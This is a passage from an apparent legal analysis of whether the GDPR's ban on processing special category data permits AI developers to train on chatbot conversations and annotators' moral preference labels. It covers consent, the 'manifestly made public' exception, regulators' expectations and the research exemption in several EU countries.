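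*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a similar collection. A detection tool flagged a name, address or other identifying detail in more than 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's creators had already run software to remove such details. Some of these were false alarms, such as program code mistaken for web addresses, and many of the names came from stories. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive topic such as drug use or sexual preferences.

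Politics and religion came up in only 0.7% of the conversations. The example given is a question about how to bring down North Korea's leader, which would reveal little about most people who asked it. However, WildChat may not be typical, because its users had agreed to share their chats and some may have used it to hide forbidden requests from OpenAI.

More recent research uses complete ChatGPT histories that people download and donate. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of them. Of the messages it flagged, 2.98% concerned religion and 1.50% political views. Counting unflagged messages too, a history of 1,000 messages would contain on average about ten disclosures about religion and five about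 political views.

None of these studies counted moral judgments separately. *What should AI forget?* (2026), a taxonomy of sensitive information in chatbots' memory, puts moral beliefs in the same category as religious and political ones. Article 9 doesn't list moral beliefs, so it covers a moral remark in a chat only if the remark reveals one of the traits it does list.

Health information, which Article 9 also covers, is much more common. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found it in 21.31% of the ChatGPT conversations it analysed. A developer that collects chats to learn about its users' values will therefore also collect sensitive data unrelated to values.

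Sensitive disclosures may make up a small share of the text and still affect a large share of the people. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the notes that ChatGPT stores about users for later conversations. They had GPT-4o check 2,050 notes from 80 users for special category data, as defined by the GDPR. Only 7% of the notes contained such data, but 54% of the users had at least one note that did. OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked, yet only 4% of all the notes followed an explicit request. The percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

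Users also disclose a lot about other people. A user who asks for moral advice on whether to boycott her brother's church wedding reveals something about his religion. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found personal data in 35% of the conversations of 300 users. Information about family and friends was the second most common type, almost level with location. Disclosure was most frequent when people treated ChatGPT as a companion. The share of participants who disclosed something personal rose from between 60% and 70% early in the data, which begins in 2023, to above 90% later.

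Removing users' explicit statements about themselves doesn't make a chat history anonymous. Zaman and Garimella deleted messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a language model to infer such traits from the remaining messages. Its F1 score was 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender.

The evidence is weaker for beliefs. Among 212 Indian users, the model scored 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting preference. If four-fifths of them were Hindu, as in India overall, a model that always answered "Hindu" would also score 0.71. The voting score is low even though the model may have read some users' views directly, since the filter did not target political statements. The model also relied on stereotypes and misidentified half of the women as men. Such mistakes do little to protect developers legally, because the ban applies even if the revealed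 information is wrong.

### How developers use the conversations

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 privacy documents from six American developers and concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The table shows the position in May 2025, updated for a change Anthropic announced that August.

| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Offers a way to opt out | Lists user feedback as training data |
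|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently, from a notice in the chatbot | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Not specified |

The entry for Google is unclear because King and colleagues say in one place that it offers an opt-out and in another that they found no clear way to opt out. They based their review mainly on Californian law, so it does not establish what each company does with Europeans' chats. The policies also change often. Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had opted in until it switched to an opt-out. It now keeps chats for five years, or for 30 days if the user opts out of training.

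User feedback includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which work somewhat like preference labels. A thumbs-down alone reveals almost nothing, but the developer can read it alongside the question and the answer. If a user asks whether abortion is murder and gives a thumbs-down to an answer that defends a right to choose, the rating can reveal as much as an annotator's choice. The rating may also remain linked to the user's account. Participants in Karnam and colleagues' study could download files from OpenAI that included a list of the responses they had rated.

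Of the six companies, only Microsoft described removing sensitive personal data from chats before training. Google and OpenAI told users that human reviewers might read their conversations. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifiable information. The reporters identified at least one user from the material.

*AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a critique by a German law professor, reproduces the September 2025 version of Meta's objection form for European users. Users could object to training on their public posts and on their interactions with Meta's AI features. Meta promised not to train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shared them with its AI, so one participant could make everyone's messages available for training.

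### When one message affects the whole log

In Meta v Bundeskartellamt, the CJEU held that if a dataset contains even one sensitive item that the controller cannot separate at collection, the ban covers the whole dataset. This rule fits chat logs much better than tables of labels, because a user can ask for a recipe and mention in the same message that the guests keep kosher.

The court did not define how large a set is. Suppose that 1.5% of messages disclose the user's religion or politics, roughly the rate that Zaman and Garimella found. If such messages are spread evenly, the probability that a history of n messages contains at least one is

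P = 1 − 0.985ⁿ

This gives 78% for 100 messages and 99% for 300. Real disclosures are concentrated among certain users and conversations, so fewer histories would contain one. But Dash and colleagues found sensitive notes about more than half of their participants. If the set is a single conversation, the developer needs an exception for a small share of its data. If it is a user's history, the developer needs one for most heavy users, and if it is the entire training file, for all of the data.

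A developer has to receive a message to answer it, but it doesn't have to copy the message into a training set. It could first run a classifier on each conversation and copy only those without sensitive data. If a court treated the copying as the relevant collection, this check would happen before any sensitive data was collected. However, "collection" more naturally means the moment when the user sends the message, and the classifier would run only after that.

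The classifier would also make mistakes. Zaman and Garimella's data contained about 19,000 disclosures about religion or politics. A filter that caught 95% of them would leave about 960 in the training set, and under the CJEU's rule one is enough to trigger Article 9. Current language models may do better than 95%, but no filter will catch every hint of sensitive information in millions of conversations. On a strict reading, a developer that trains on ordinary chats therefore needs an Article 9 exception for the sensitive data the filter misses, including data about people who have never used the chatbot.

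### Has the user made the information public?

The ban does not apply to data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". The CJEU interprets this exception narrowly. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt, it held that people do not make their interests public by visiting a website. Even pressing a "like" or "share" button counts only if the user has knowingly chosen to make the information available to an unlimited number of people.

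The court returned to the exception in *Schrems v Meta* (2024), case C-446/21. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned at a public panel discussion that he was gay. The court accepted that he might have made this fact manifestly public, but held that his statement did not allow Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation, obtained outside its platform, to target advertising at him.

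A private chat hardly fits this exception, because the user is writing to a company's software, usually without any wish to reach an audience. Someone who campaigns publicly against abortion has not published the doubts they confide to a chatbot. After *Schrems v Meta*, it would be difficult to argue that the developer may use those doubts because the person has spoken publicly on the subject.

Shared conversations come closer to qualifying for the exception for information that the person concerned has made public. King and colleagues report that OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared, then withdrew the feature after a public backlash. A user who sends a friend a link has not clearly chosen an unlimited audience. WildChat's users agreed more deliberately to the release of their chats, so a developer would have a better argument for applying the exception there. But that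 argument covers only the users' own data, because a user cannot make information public on behalf of a brother or a colleague.

The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) presents the preliminary views of national authorities that were investigating ChatGPT. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the report accepts that the exception for data someone has manifestly made public could apply in principle, but warns that public access alone does not show that the person manifestly made the data public.

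### Does the ban wait for a complaint?

The other possible way to avoid the ban on processing sensitive data comes from *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), case C-136/17. Four people had asked Google to remove search results that led to pages about them, some of which concerned politics, religion or criminal proceedings. Google refused, and the French data protection authority, the CNIL, rejected their complaints. The CJEU held that the ban applies to search engines, but only within the operator's responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In practice, the operator must examine a link when the person concerned asks for its removal, but need not check the whole web in advance.

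If the same rule applied to AI training, a developer could collect everything and deal with sensitive data only when someone complained. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted a version of this argument in May 2025. Meta had announced that it would train its AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts and their interactions with its AI model. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, applied for an urgent order to stop the training on public posts only, so the court did not rule on the chats.

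The court refused the order on 23 May, finding that Meta could rely on legitimate interest under Article 6. It also rejected the objection based on Article 9. heise online's *Cologne ruling* explains that the judges treated sensitive facts in users' own public posts as manifestly made public, because an average user must know that anyone can see them. That reasoning could not cover what users had written about other people. For those people, the court assumed, without being entirely sure, that Article 9's ban needed "activation" by a request to remove their data from the post or the training set.

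The court also gave weight to Meta's safeguards, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). Users could object without technical difficulty, and the court thought six weeks was long enough for them to decide. These safeguards help justify processing under Article 6, but the right to object is not among the exceptions in Article 9(2).

Before the court published its reasons, Mondaq suggested the ruling might be criticized for letting Meta's interest prevail even though the posts could include special category data. Legitimate interest does not lift Article 9's ban on processing such data, and the published reasons only partly address this problem. The court named an exception for users' own posts, but for everyone else it had to postpone the ban.

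The comparison with search engines is weak. A search engine directs people to pages that others have published, and it could hardly operate if it had to examine every page first. A developer chooses which data to copy into its own product and can leave some of it out. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt, the CJEU also linked the ban to the moment of collection, not to a later complaint. A ban that applies only after a complaint does little to protect people who don't know that the data exists. Someone mentioned in a public post might find it, but a man whose sister tells a chatbot about his conversion to Islam has no way to know that there is anything to complain about.

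Pesch notes that Meta's users can object only to future use of their data for training, so even a prompt request may come too late. Her other criticisms of the Cologne case mostly concern its evidence. She argues that the court relied too heavily on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page press release the Irish regulator issued the night before the hearing. Some of her account comes from two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the consumer organisation's side.

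The ruling came after a summary examination and, as Mondaq points out, does not bind other courts. Hamburg's data protection authority had announced at the hearing that it would try to stop Meta in Germany, but it dropped the plan after the judgment. A Dutch foundation then applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein, which dismissed the application in August 2025 because the matter was not urgent enough. Neither court decided whether Article 9 allows training on private chats.

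One part of the Cologne ruling might still help developers that use chats. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the court suggested that a company might need to explain less when training improves the product that collected the data, because users are more likely to expect it. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer probably expects the company to use the rating to improve the chatbot. That expectation helps the developer under Article 6, but it does not lift the ban in Article 9 or extend to the people the user describes.

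### What the regulators expect

Many developers warn users not to type in anything confidential. The ChatGPT taskforce did not think such warnings transfer responsibility to the user. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the taskforce's view that people "will sooner or later input personal data" into a public chatbot. OpenAI therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that it prohibited the input. The Decoder reports that the regulators also want companies to tell users that their messages may be used as training data.

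The taskforce recommends filtering out special category data during and after collection. According to William Fry, an Irish law firm, the safeguards in the report include precise collection criteria, excluding certain types of data and certain sources, and deleting or anonymising personal data. This advice is easier to follow for web pages than for conversations, because a developer can exclude a website for church members in advance but can't predict which users will mention church.

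Filtering is also poorly suited to value alignment, because removing every conversation about abortion, religion or immigration protects users but discards much of the moral preference data that the developer wanted. A weaker filter would keep more of that data but increase the developer's need for an exception. The taskforce's recommendations can reduce the harm from processing, but Article 9(2) contains no exception for controllers that filter carefully.

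Seven months later, the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024, its main statement on AI models, but left out special category data. The format partly explains the gap. Velli notes in *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* that an opinion of this type answers only the questions that a national authority has submitted. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* adds that the board also left out the compatibility of purposes, the question of when a company may reuse data for something other than its original purpose. This matters for chats because users usually write them to get an answer.

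The opinion's advice on ordinary personal data still gives some idea of what a regulator would look for. Slaughter and May lists pseudonymisation and an unconditional right to opt out from the start among the measures that can help a developer justify its legitimate interest. An opt-out offered before training is more useful than one offered afterwards, because the developer can still remove the conversation. But it gives no choice to third parties, who have no account and receive no notice.

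Deleting the chats may not be enough if a developer has trained on them unlawfully. The opinion allows regulators to impose fines, temporarily restrict processing, or order the developer to erase some or all of the dataset or retrain the model, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. The EDPB also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check appropriately whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. A business that buys a chatbot trained on user conversations may therefore have to ask where those conversations came from and how the developer handled the sensitive ones.

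## Can annotators and users give valid explicit consent?

Explicit consent is the most direct exception in Article 9(2), because a developer can ask people for permission to use their moral views. The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes. For special category data, consent must also be explicit, and under Article 7 it must be as easy to withdraw as to give.

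The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain how regulators interpret these conditions. Even if a salaried annotator, a crowd worker paid per task and a chatbot user who sees a training setting all clicked the same button, their consent would not be equally valid.

### Free choice at work

The EDPB thinks employees can rarely consent freely to their employer's use of their data, because they depend on the employer and may fear the consequences of refusing. It makes an exception only where refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew wants to film part of an office. The employer asks everyone who sits there for consent and gives those who decline equivalent desks elsewhere during filming.

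An employer could organise labelling in a similar way. Staff who don't want to judge answers about abortion could check spreadsheet formulas instead, for the same pay and with the same prospects. The employer should not ask why, since the answer might reveal the belief the employee wanted to keep private. Alternative work would be hard to arrange at a company that produces only moral preference data. The Article 9 exception for employment law is unlikely to help, because it is difficult to imagine a labour law that requires a company to collect its staff's views on euthanasia.

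Crowd workers can depend on a platform much as employees depend on an employer. Recital 39 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, states that their consent "cannot be assumed to be freely given", because they often cannot refuse without harming their position on the platform, and that platforms should therefore not rely on it to process their data. The directive covers online work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, and its data rules also protect the self-employed.

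The recital does not settle the matter for AI developers. Recitals help interpret a law but are not binding by themselves. This one concerns platforms, but a developer that orders labels is usually a platform's customer. The directive also covers only platforms that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

Most member states are also late in implementing the directive, which they had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, reported the day before the deadline that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported that all but four states missed it. A directive generally cannot impose duties on a private company until national law does. However, the recital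 presents its view of consent as a consequence of the GDPR, which already applies, so a regulator could cite the recital now.

Article 7 of the directive also prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to infer workers' political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and it has no exception for consent. Once this rule is in national law, a platform will not be allowed to estimate workers' politics from their labels to decide who gets which tasks.

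### Whether payment undermines consent

The GDPR allows incentives, but the controller must show that people still had a free choice. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), released in April as a consultation draft, suggest comparing the payment with the person's income. Compensation for lost earnings normally leaves consent free, but a payment that forms a significant part of someone's regular income is more likely to undermine it.

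Suppose two people each earn €1,500 a month. One earns €6 of that from a half-hour survey on moral questions, or 0.4% of her income. The other earns €1,200 from similar tasks at the same hourly rate, or 80% of his. She can easily turn the survey down, but he may not be able to afford to. The developer receives identical consent forms from both and usually knows nothing about their finances.

Payment raises another possible problem, because Article 7(4) of the GDPR discourages contracts that depend on consent to unnecessary data processing. The EDPB adds that consent must not be given in exchange for a contract. A paid survey of moral views pays only people who share their views, but the Article 7(4) rule concerns data that the contract doesn't need, and the survey needs those views.

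The EDPB gives the example of a manufacturer of custom-made ski goggles. The manufacturer needs short-sighted customers' prescriptions, which are health data, so it must obtain explicit consent. The EDPB considers that consent freely given, noting that customers who prefer not to share their prescription can buy standard goggles. For a crowd worker, the equivalent of standard goggles would be other tasks on the platform with similar pay.

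The result changes if the sensitive question has nothing to do with the task. A developer that pays people to rate spreadsheet formulas only if they state their religion will find it very hard to show that those people consented freely.

A chatbot can answer users' questions without the company training on them, so a company that turns away users who refuse training will struggle to obtain valid consent. It cannot rely on a competitor offering a chatbot without that condition, because the EDPB expects the company itself to offer a genuinely equivalent alternative.

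### What people need to know

People can give informed consent only if they know who the controller is, what it wants to do with their data, what kinds of data it will use, and that they can withdraw consent. Where relevant, the controller must also explain automated decisions and the risks of sending data outside the EU without adequate safeguards. The consent request must name every controller that will rely on it. A platform that keeps its client's identity secret therefore cannot collect valid consent for that client.

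Consent must also be specific to each purpose. Training a model, publishing the labels and estimating each annotator's politics to balance a panel are separate purposes, so each needs its own consent. Under the guidelines, phrases such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague. A chatbot setting called "Help improve our services" would probably be too vague as well, even if it were off by default.

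Researchers have somewhat more freedom, as do developers whose work counts as scientific research. The EDPB's draft lets them ask for broad consent to an area of research, such as criminology, when they cannot yet describe the individual projects. They should then keep participants informed and consider safeguards such as an independent oversight body. They can also use dynamic consent, asking again before each new project, which would suit a panel of annotators who return every week. Both kinds of consent can cover special category data, although the 2020 guidelines call for a stricter approach in such cases.

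Preference projects are most likely to fall short in describing the kinds of data they collect. The statement "We will collect your ratings" is accurate but omits that the ratings may reveal an annotator's religion. Annotators probably can't explicitly consent to the use of sensitive data if nobody has told them they are providing it.

People can consent only for themselves, so even informed consent from every user would not cover what chat logs reveal about the users' friends and relatives.

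### What makes consent explicit

Consent is explicit if the person makes an express statement of agreement. A signature is the most obvious way to make one, but an electronic form, an email or a recorded phone call can also work. The EDPB accepts a screen with "Yes" and "No" boxes if the text reads "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data". It rejects "It is clear to me that my data will be processed", which shows only that the person knows about the processing. A controller can also ask people to confirm their agreement in a second step, for example by clicking a link in an email.

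Accepting terms of service is not even ordinary consent under the GDPR. Ordinary consent requires a clear action separate from agreeing to a contract, so the EDPB rules out blanket acceptance of terms and conditions. The users whose conversations appear in LMSYS-Chat-1M accepted the website's terms, which would not be explicit consent. The same problem applies to a data clause in an employment contract or in the terms a crowd worker accepts when joining a platform.

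A company that trains on chats by default does not obtain explicit consent by offering an opt-out, because a user who leaves the setting alone has done nothing to agree. The EDPB does not accept silence, pre-ticked boxes or opt-outs as consent. The six developers in King and colleagues' review appeared to train on chats by default.

A setting that is off until the user turns it on is much better. It could count as explicit consent if the text beside it clearly states that the user agrees to training on what the chats reveal about their religion, politics and health. The company would also need a record of the choice and of the wording shown at the time, because Article 7(1) requires it to prove that the user consented.

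Answering a question is not explicit consent either. An annotator who types an opinion on abortion does so deliberately, but has not said what the developer may do with that opinion.

### How Prolific handles sensitive questions

Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants, leaves most of the legal responsibility to the researcher. Prolific's *Getting consent* tells researchers to explain what data they will collect, how they will use and store it, and how participants can withdraw. If the data includes religious or political beliefs, the consent form must mention them explicitly. Participants then click a button or tick a box, and the researcher stores a timestamped record of their consent with their Prolific ID.

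Other rules make it easier to refuse. Prolific's *Personal information in studies* says that participants can return a study without harming their account and that most researchers may not ask for identifying details. For generative AI studies with disturbing content, Prolific's *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content* advises researchers to label tasks by type and severity and let participants skip them without penalty. Participants must be adults. Prolific is also testing a short-survey feature in which it allows no special category data.

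These rules come fairly close to what the GDPR requires, but have two gaps. The consent page does not mention inferred beliefs, so a researcher who asks only for comparisons between chatbot answers might think they have nothing sensitive to declare. It also tells researchers to ask whether participants consent "to taking part in your study". The EDPB distinguishes consent to take part in research, which is usually an ethical requirement, from consent to the processing of personal data. Researchers can ask for both on one form, but they have to keep the two requests clearly separate.

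### Withdrawal after training

People can withdraw consent at any time, without giving up anything they are entitled to. For a crowd worker, this should mean keeping the fee for completed tasks, because having to repay it would make withdrawal costly. If the worker consented by clicking on a website, the EDPB expects the same website to offer a way to withdraw. The University of Edinburgh's *Web-based studies* guidance instead tells participants by default to contact the researcher, which takes more effort than a click.

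When someone withdraws consent, the developer has to stop using their data and, unless it has another legal basis for keeping the data, delete it. For annotator A-20417, the data would include the choices, the written reasons, the stated religion and any estimate of the annotator's beliefs. The vendor would also have to delete its copies, but the platform could keep payment records it needs for other reasons. The developer cannot quietly switch to legitimate interest to keep the labels, and it must leave them out of the next training run.

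The Edinburgh guidance points out that researchers who cannot connect participants to their data may be unable to delete it. To remove an annotator's labels after they withdraw, researchers therefore need the same identifier that makes a history of labels so revealing.

Universities often set a deadline after which participants can no longer withdraw their data. Birkbeck's *Proposal to conduct research for ethical approval application form* tells researchers to explain when this will be, for example once the data has become part of a larger dataset. Under the GDPR, such a deadline is safe only if the data is anonymous by then. Merging A-20417's labels into a larger file does not make them anonymous if each row still carries the identifier.

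The GDPR allows a researcher to refuse a deletion request if deleting the data would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB considers this more likely when a study has few participants and each person's data matters a great deal. A developer with thousands of annotators could rarely use that argument, and even then the developer would need a legal basis to keep the data.

Publication makes deletion harder because the developer cannot remove copies that other people have downloaded. Article 17(2) of the GDPR requires the developer to take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that a participant has requested deletion. Advising participants to leave out identifying details, as Anthropic did before publishing its interviews, can reduce the risk, but participants still have the right to withdraw.

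The effect of withdrawing consent on models already trained is less clear, and the 2020 guidelines do not discuss it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so a training run that relied on valid consent remains lawful, but whether the developer can keep using the model is open to dispute.

The duty to delete covers personal data, and the influence of A-20417's labels on a reward model's scores is not by itself personal data. If nobody can learn anything about A-20417 from the model, the developer can probably keep it. If the model takes the annotator's identifier as an input, the developer should delete what the model stores about that person's preferences. If the developer cannot remove this information separately, it may have to retrain the model.

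A single annotator's choices can seldom be recovered from the final language model either. The risk of recovery is greater if the developer trained the model on written reasons or chat messages, since language models sometimes reproduce their training text. Blocking that output might protect the person in practice, but it is doubtful whether this would count as deletion if the text could still be extracted.

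### A consent statement that names the inference risk

A consent request for a project on moral questions might read roughly as follows, with an invented developer called Company X:

> Company X would like to use your answers to train AI models to respond to ethical questions. You will compare 40 pairs of answers on subjects such as abortion, assisted dying and migration.
>
> Your choices may reveal your religion, philosophical beliefs or political opinions, even though nobody will ask you about them directly. One choice usually reveals little, but all 40 together may reveal a lot. Conclusions that people draw from them may also be wrong.
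>
> Company X will store your choices under a code. The recruitment platform can link this code to your name.
>
> You can decline, skip questions or stop at any time. This will not affect your account or your invitations to other studies, and you will keep your payment for the work you have done.
>
> You can withdraw your consent on your study page. Company X will then delete your answers and stop using them for training. It may keep models it has already trained if they contain no information about you. It cannot delete published copies that other people have downloaded.
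>
> I consent to Company X using my answers, including what they reveal about my religion, philosophical beliefs and political opinions, to train its AI models. Yes / No
>
> I consent to Company X publishing my answers under a code. Yes / No

A longer privacy notice could cover storage periods, recipients and transfers outside the EU. Someone who answers "Yes" to training and "No" to publication should still be able to take part and receive the full fee. The warning may put some people off, perhaps especially those whose views would cause them trouble if exposed, which could make the panel less representative. Leaving the warning out would not be a lawful solution, because participants would not have given informed consent.

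### Can anyone consent to unknown inferences?

A sceptic might argue that no such statement can work. Nobody knows what future software will be able to deduce from 40 choices, and people click through so many consent requests that they stop reading them. The EDPB acknowledges this "click fatigue" and expects controllers to address it.

People can give valid consent without foreseeing every possible deduction from their data, but they need to know who will use it, for what purpose and what kind of information it may reveal. If the developer later wants to use the answers to profile participants' politics, it has to ask for consent again because that is a new purpose. Click fatigue is less of a problem in a study that someone has chosen to join than in a pop-up that blocks access to a website.

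If an adult joins a values study knowing that it concerns moral views, and could have declined without loss, this is close to the ordinary case of valid consent. Surveys of political opinion work in much the same way. The EDPB's draft gives the example of a private institute that recruits people through a survey company to ask about their political views, but the example explains who is responsible for the data and does not assess consent. The case for valid consent is much weaker if the participant depends on such studies for most of their income.

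## When can the research exemption replace consent?

Consent cannot cover everyone whose views end up in a training set. A developer may have no way to reach the annotators behind an old dataset, and chatbot users cannot consent for the relatives they describe. The research exemption in Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR can allow sensitive data to be processed without consent, but only where another EU law or a national law permits the research. National laws differ considerably.

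### What the exemption requires

Suppose a university wants to know how people in several countries think a chatbot should discuss assisted dying. It plans to collect 200 labels from each of 3,000 annotators, enough for many of their histories to reveal religious or political views. To rely on the exemption, the university has to meet five conditions:

- its purpose is scientific research
- it needs the sensitive data for that purpose
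- an EU or national law permits the processing
- that law is proportionate to its aim and respects the essence of the right to data protection
- the university applies the safeguards in that law and in Article 89(1) of the GDPR

Necessity depends on the research question. To find out whether views on abortion predict views on assisted dying, the university must link each annotator's labels, so it needs identifiers but not names. If it only wants to know how often annotators prefer each answer, it can leave out the identifiers and may not need the exemption.

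The legal basis is the condition a developer is most likely to overlook. The EDPB's draft guidelines on research were open for comment until 25 June 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026). In them, the board expects controllers to show that the law they cite covers their project. If no law does, controllers can ask for explicit consent instead. EU law offers little help with moral preference data. One of the board's examples, the European Health Data Space regulation, concerns health data. Most projects will therefore depend on national law.

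Article 89(1) requires safeguards that keep the data to a minimum. Researchers must work without identifiable data if they can still achieve their purpose. Otherwise, they can use measures such as pseudonymisation. The EDPB also suggests independent oversight, secure computing environments, confidentiality agreements and conditions on later use. Anyone who processes sensitive data on a large scale must carry out a data protection impact assessment.

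A university can often rely on a public task assigned by law as its Article 6 basis. A company will more likely rely on legitimate interest. The board accepts that genuine research often carries significant weight in that assessment, even if the company hopes to profit from it.

The main difference for annotators is that they have no consent to withdraw. They can still object to the processing, but the controller may refuse if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

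### Four national versions

The table compares the general research rules in four countries.

| Country | Must researchers seek consent first? | Must they weigh interests? | Do they need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | Yes, and the researcher's interest must substantially outweigh the person's | No |
| Netherlands | Yes, unless asking is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | The research must serve a public interest and must not harm privacy disproportionately | No |
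| Ireland | No, except in health research | The processing must be necessary and proportionate | No, except for health research without consent |
| France | No | An important public interest must make the processing necessary | The data protection authority must first publish a reasoned opinion |

The German rule is in section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which covers private companies as well as federal bodies. Researchers must anonymise sensitive data as soon as the research purpose allows, and until then they must store identifying details separately. They may publish personal data only with consent, or if publication is indispensable for presenting findings about contemporary history. A company that collected coded labels under section 27 would therefore generally need the annotators' consent to put them online if readers might identify the annotators. Most German universities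 belong to a federal state and follow that state's data protection law instead.

Article 24 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR is of little use for new preference projects, because researchers can easily ask annotators for consent when they log in to a labelling platform. The exemption is more promising for old datasets whose contributors are hard to trace, or for data about people mentioned in chat logs.

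Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 is more flexible. Its general research rule requires suitable safeguards but does not require researchers to ask for consent first. Separate regulations for health research normally require explicit consent, unless a committee decides that the public interest in the research significantly outweighs the need for consent. Those regulations would not usually cover a study of moral views, but they might cover one that recruits hospice patients to discuss assisted dying.

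France's exemption, in Article 44 of its data protection act, covers public research, so a commercial developer working alone would struggle to use it, whatever the scientific quality of its work.

The EDPB names the German and French provisions as examples of laws intended to support the exemption, but it has not reviewed them, so either law may fail to satisfy the GDPR.

The research exemption is also harder to use with international panels. France applies its national rules to people who live in France, even if the controller is elsewhere, while Germany applies its own to companies that process data in Germany. A laboratory in Berlin with annotators in Lyon may therefore have to satisfy both sets of rules. For a panel spread over ten countries, asking everyone for consent could easily be less work than relying on the exemption.

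### Does aligning a commercial model count as research?

The GDPR does not define scientific research, but Recital 159 calls for a broad interpretation that includes "technological development and demonstration", applied research and privately funded research. A developer could argue that alignment qualifies, since nobody fully understands how to give a model good values and each round of training tests an idea about how to do it.

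This argument is too broad, because it would cover almost any software company that tests two versions of a product. The EDPB insists that the concept "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning". Its draft sets out six factors based on several sources. For example, it cites the European Data Protection Supervisor's preliminary opinion of January 2020 to support the need for oversight and verifiable results. The next table applies the factors to three typical projects.

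| Factor | University study | AI laboratory's published study | Routine product tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical approach | Yes, under a research plan | Yes, if the team sets a question and method in advance | Systematic, but usually aimed at better ratings |
| Ethical standards | Usually reviewed by a committee | Only if the laboratory arranges it | Seldom |
| Verifiable, shared results | Yes | Yes, within the limits of trade secrets | No |
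| Independence | Yes | Depends on who controls the questions and publication | No |
| Aim of adding to general knowledge | Yes | Yes, possibly alongside profit | Mainly commercial |
| New knowledge or a novel use of it | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

A project that meets all six factors is presumed to be research. One that misses some can still qualify, but the controller has to explain why.

Two of the board's examples resemble these cases. In the first, an AI start-up and a university study bias in generative models. Independent experts review the ethics, the researchers choose their own methods, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The board accepts this as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. In the second, a retailer analyses its customers' purchases to improve its marketing. Its own marketing staff do the work and don't share the results, so the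 board does not accept it as research. Routine tuning, where a company collects labels to make the next version of its chatbot more agreeable, looks much more like the retailer's project.

A laboratory's published study is the hardest of the three to classify, and independence is probably its weakest point. If managers can stop a paper because it finds that the company's model favours one political party, the researchers are not free to publish their results. The board does not require a university partner, but an agreement that guarantees the right to publish would help.

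Many laboratories would also want to use the same labels for research and for commercial products. Suppose one collects 100,000 labels, publishes a paper on how moral views differ between countries, and trains its next commercial model on them. The EDPB accepts that a controller can collect data for several purposes, including research. But the exemption covers only what is necessary for the research, so the laboratory needs another Article 9 exception to train the commercial model.

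The board's draft extends the research rules to supporting tasks such as sorting and labelling data, if they have a clear scientific objective. This could cover a standing panel of annotators or a vendor's work for a genuine study. In one example, a research institute recruits people to answer questions about current events, gives researchers only coded answers, and lets participants leave and have their data erased. The institute admits only projects that meet its conditions. If it also sold access to companies for product testing, that part of the work would need a different justification.

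### When a company trains on a university's dataset

A company may ask a university for its research dataset to train a commercial chatbot. The GDPR presumes that reusing data for research is compatible with the original purpose, but it does not presume this when research data is reused for another purpose. In that case, the EDPB expects the controller to apply the ordinary compatibility test in Article 6(4). Under that test, the controller considers the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for people and any safeguards. Annotators who joined a study of moral disagreement may not expect their answers to be used to train a commercial product, and the sensitivity of those answers also counts against reuse.

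Even if the purposes are compatible, the ban in Article 9 still applies. The university needs an exception to share the data, and the company needs one to train on it if the labels are still personal data when the company holds them. The research exemption covers neither step when the aim is a commercial product. If the annotators consented only to the study, the simplest solution is to ask them to consent to the new use.

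The GDPR lets controllers store personal data for longer than its original purpose requires if they will use it solely for research, archiving or statistics. A university that relied on this rule to keep its preference labels cannot then supply them for training AI products.

A licence that permits commercial use can settle copyright and contract questions, but it cannot waive the annotators' data protection rights.

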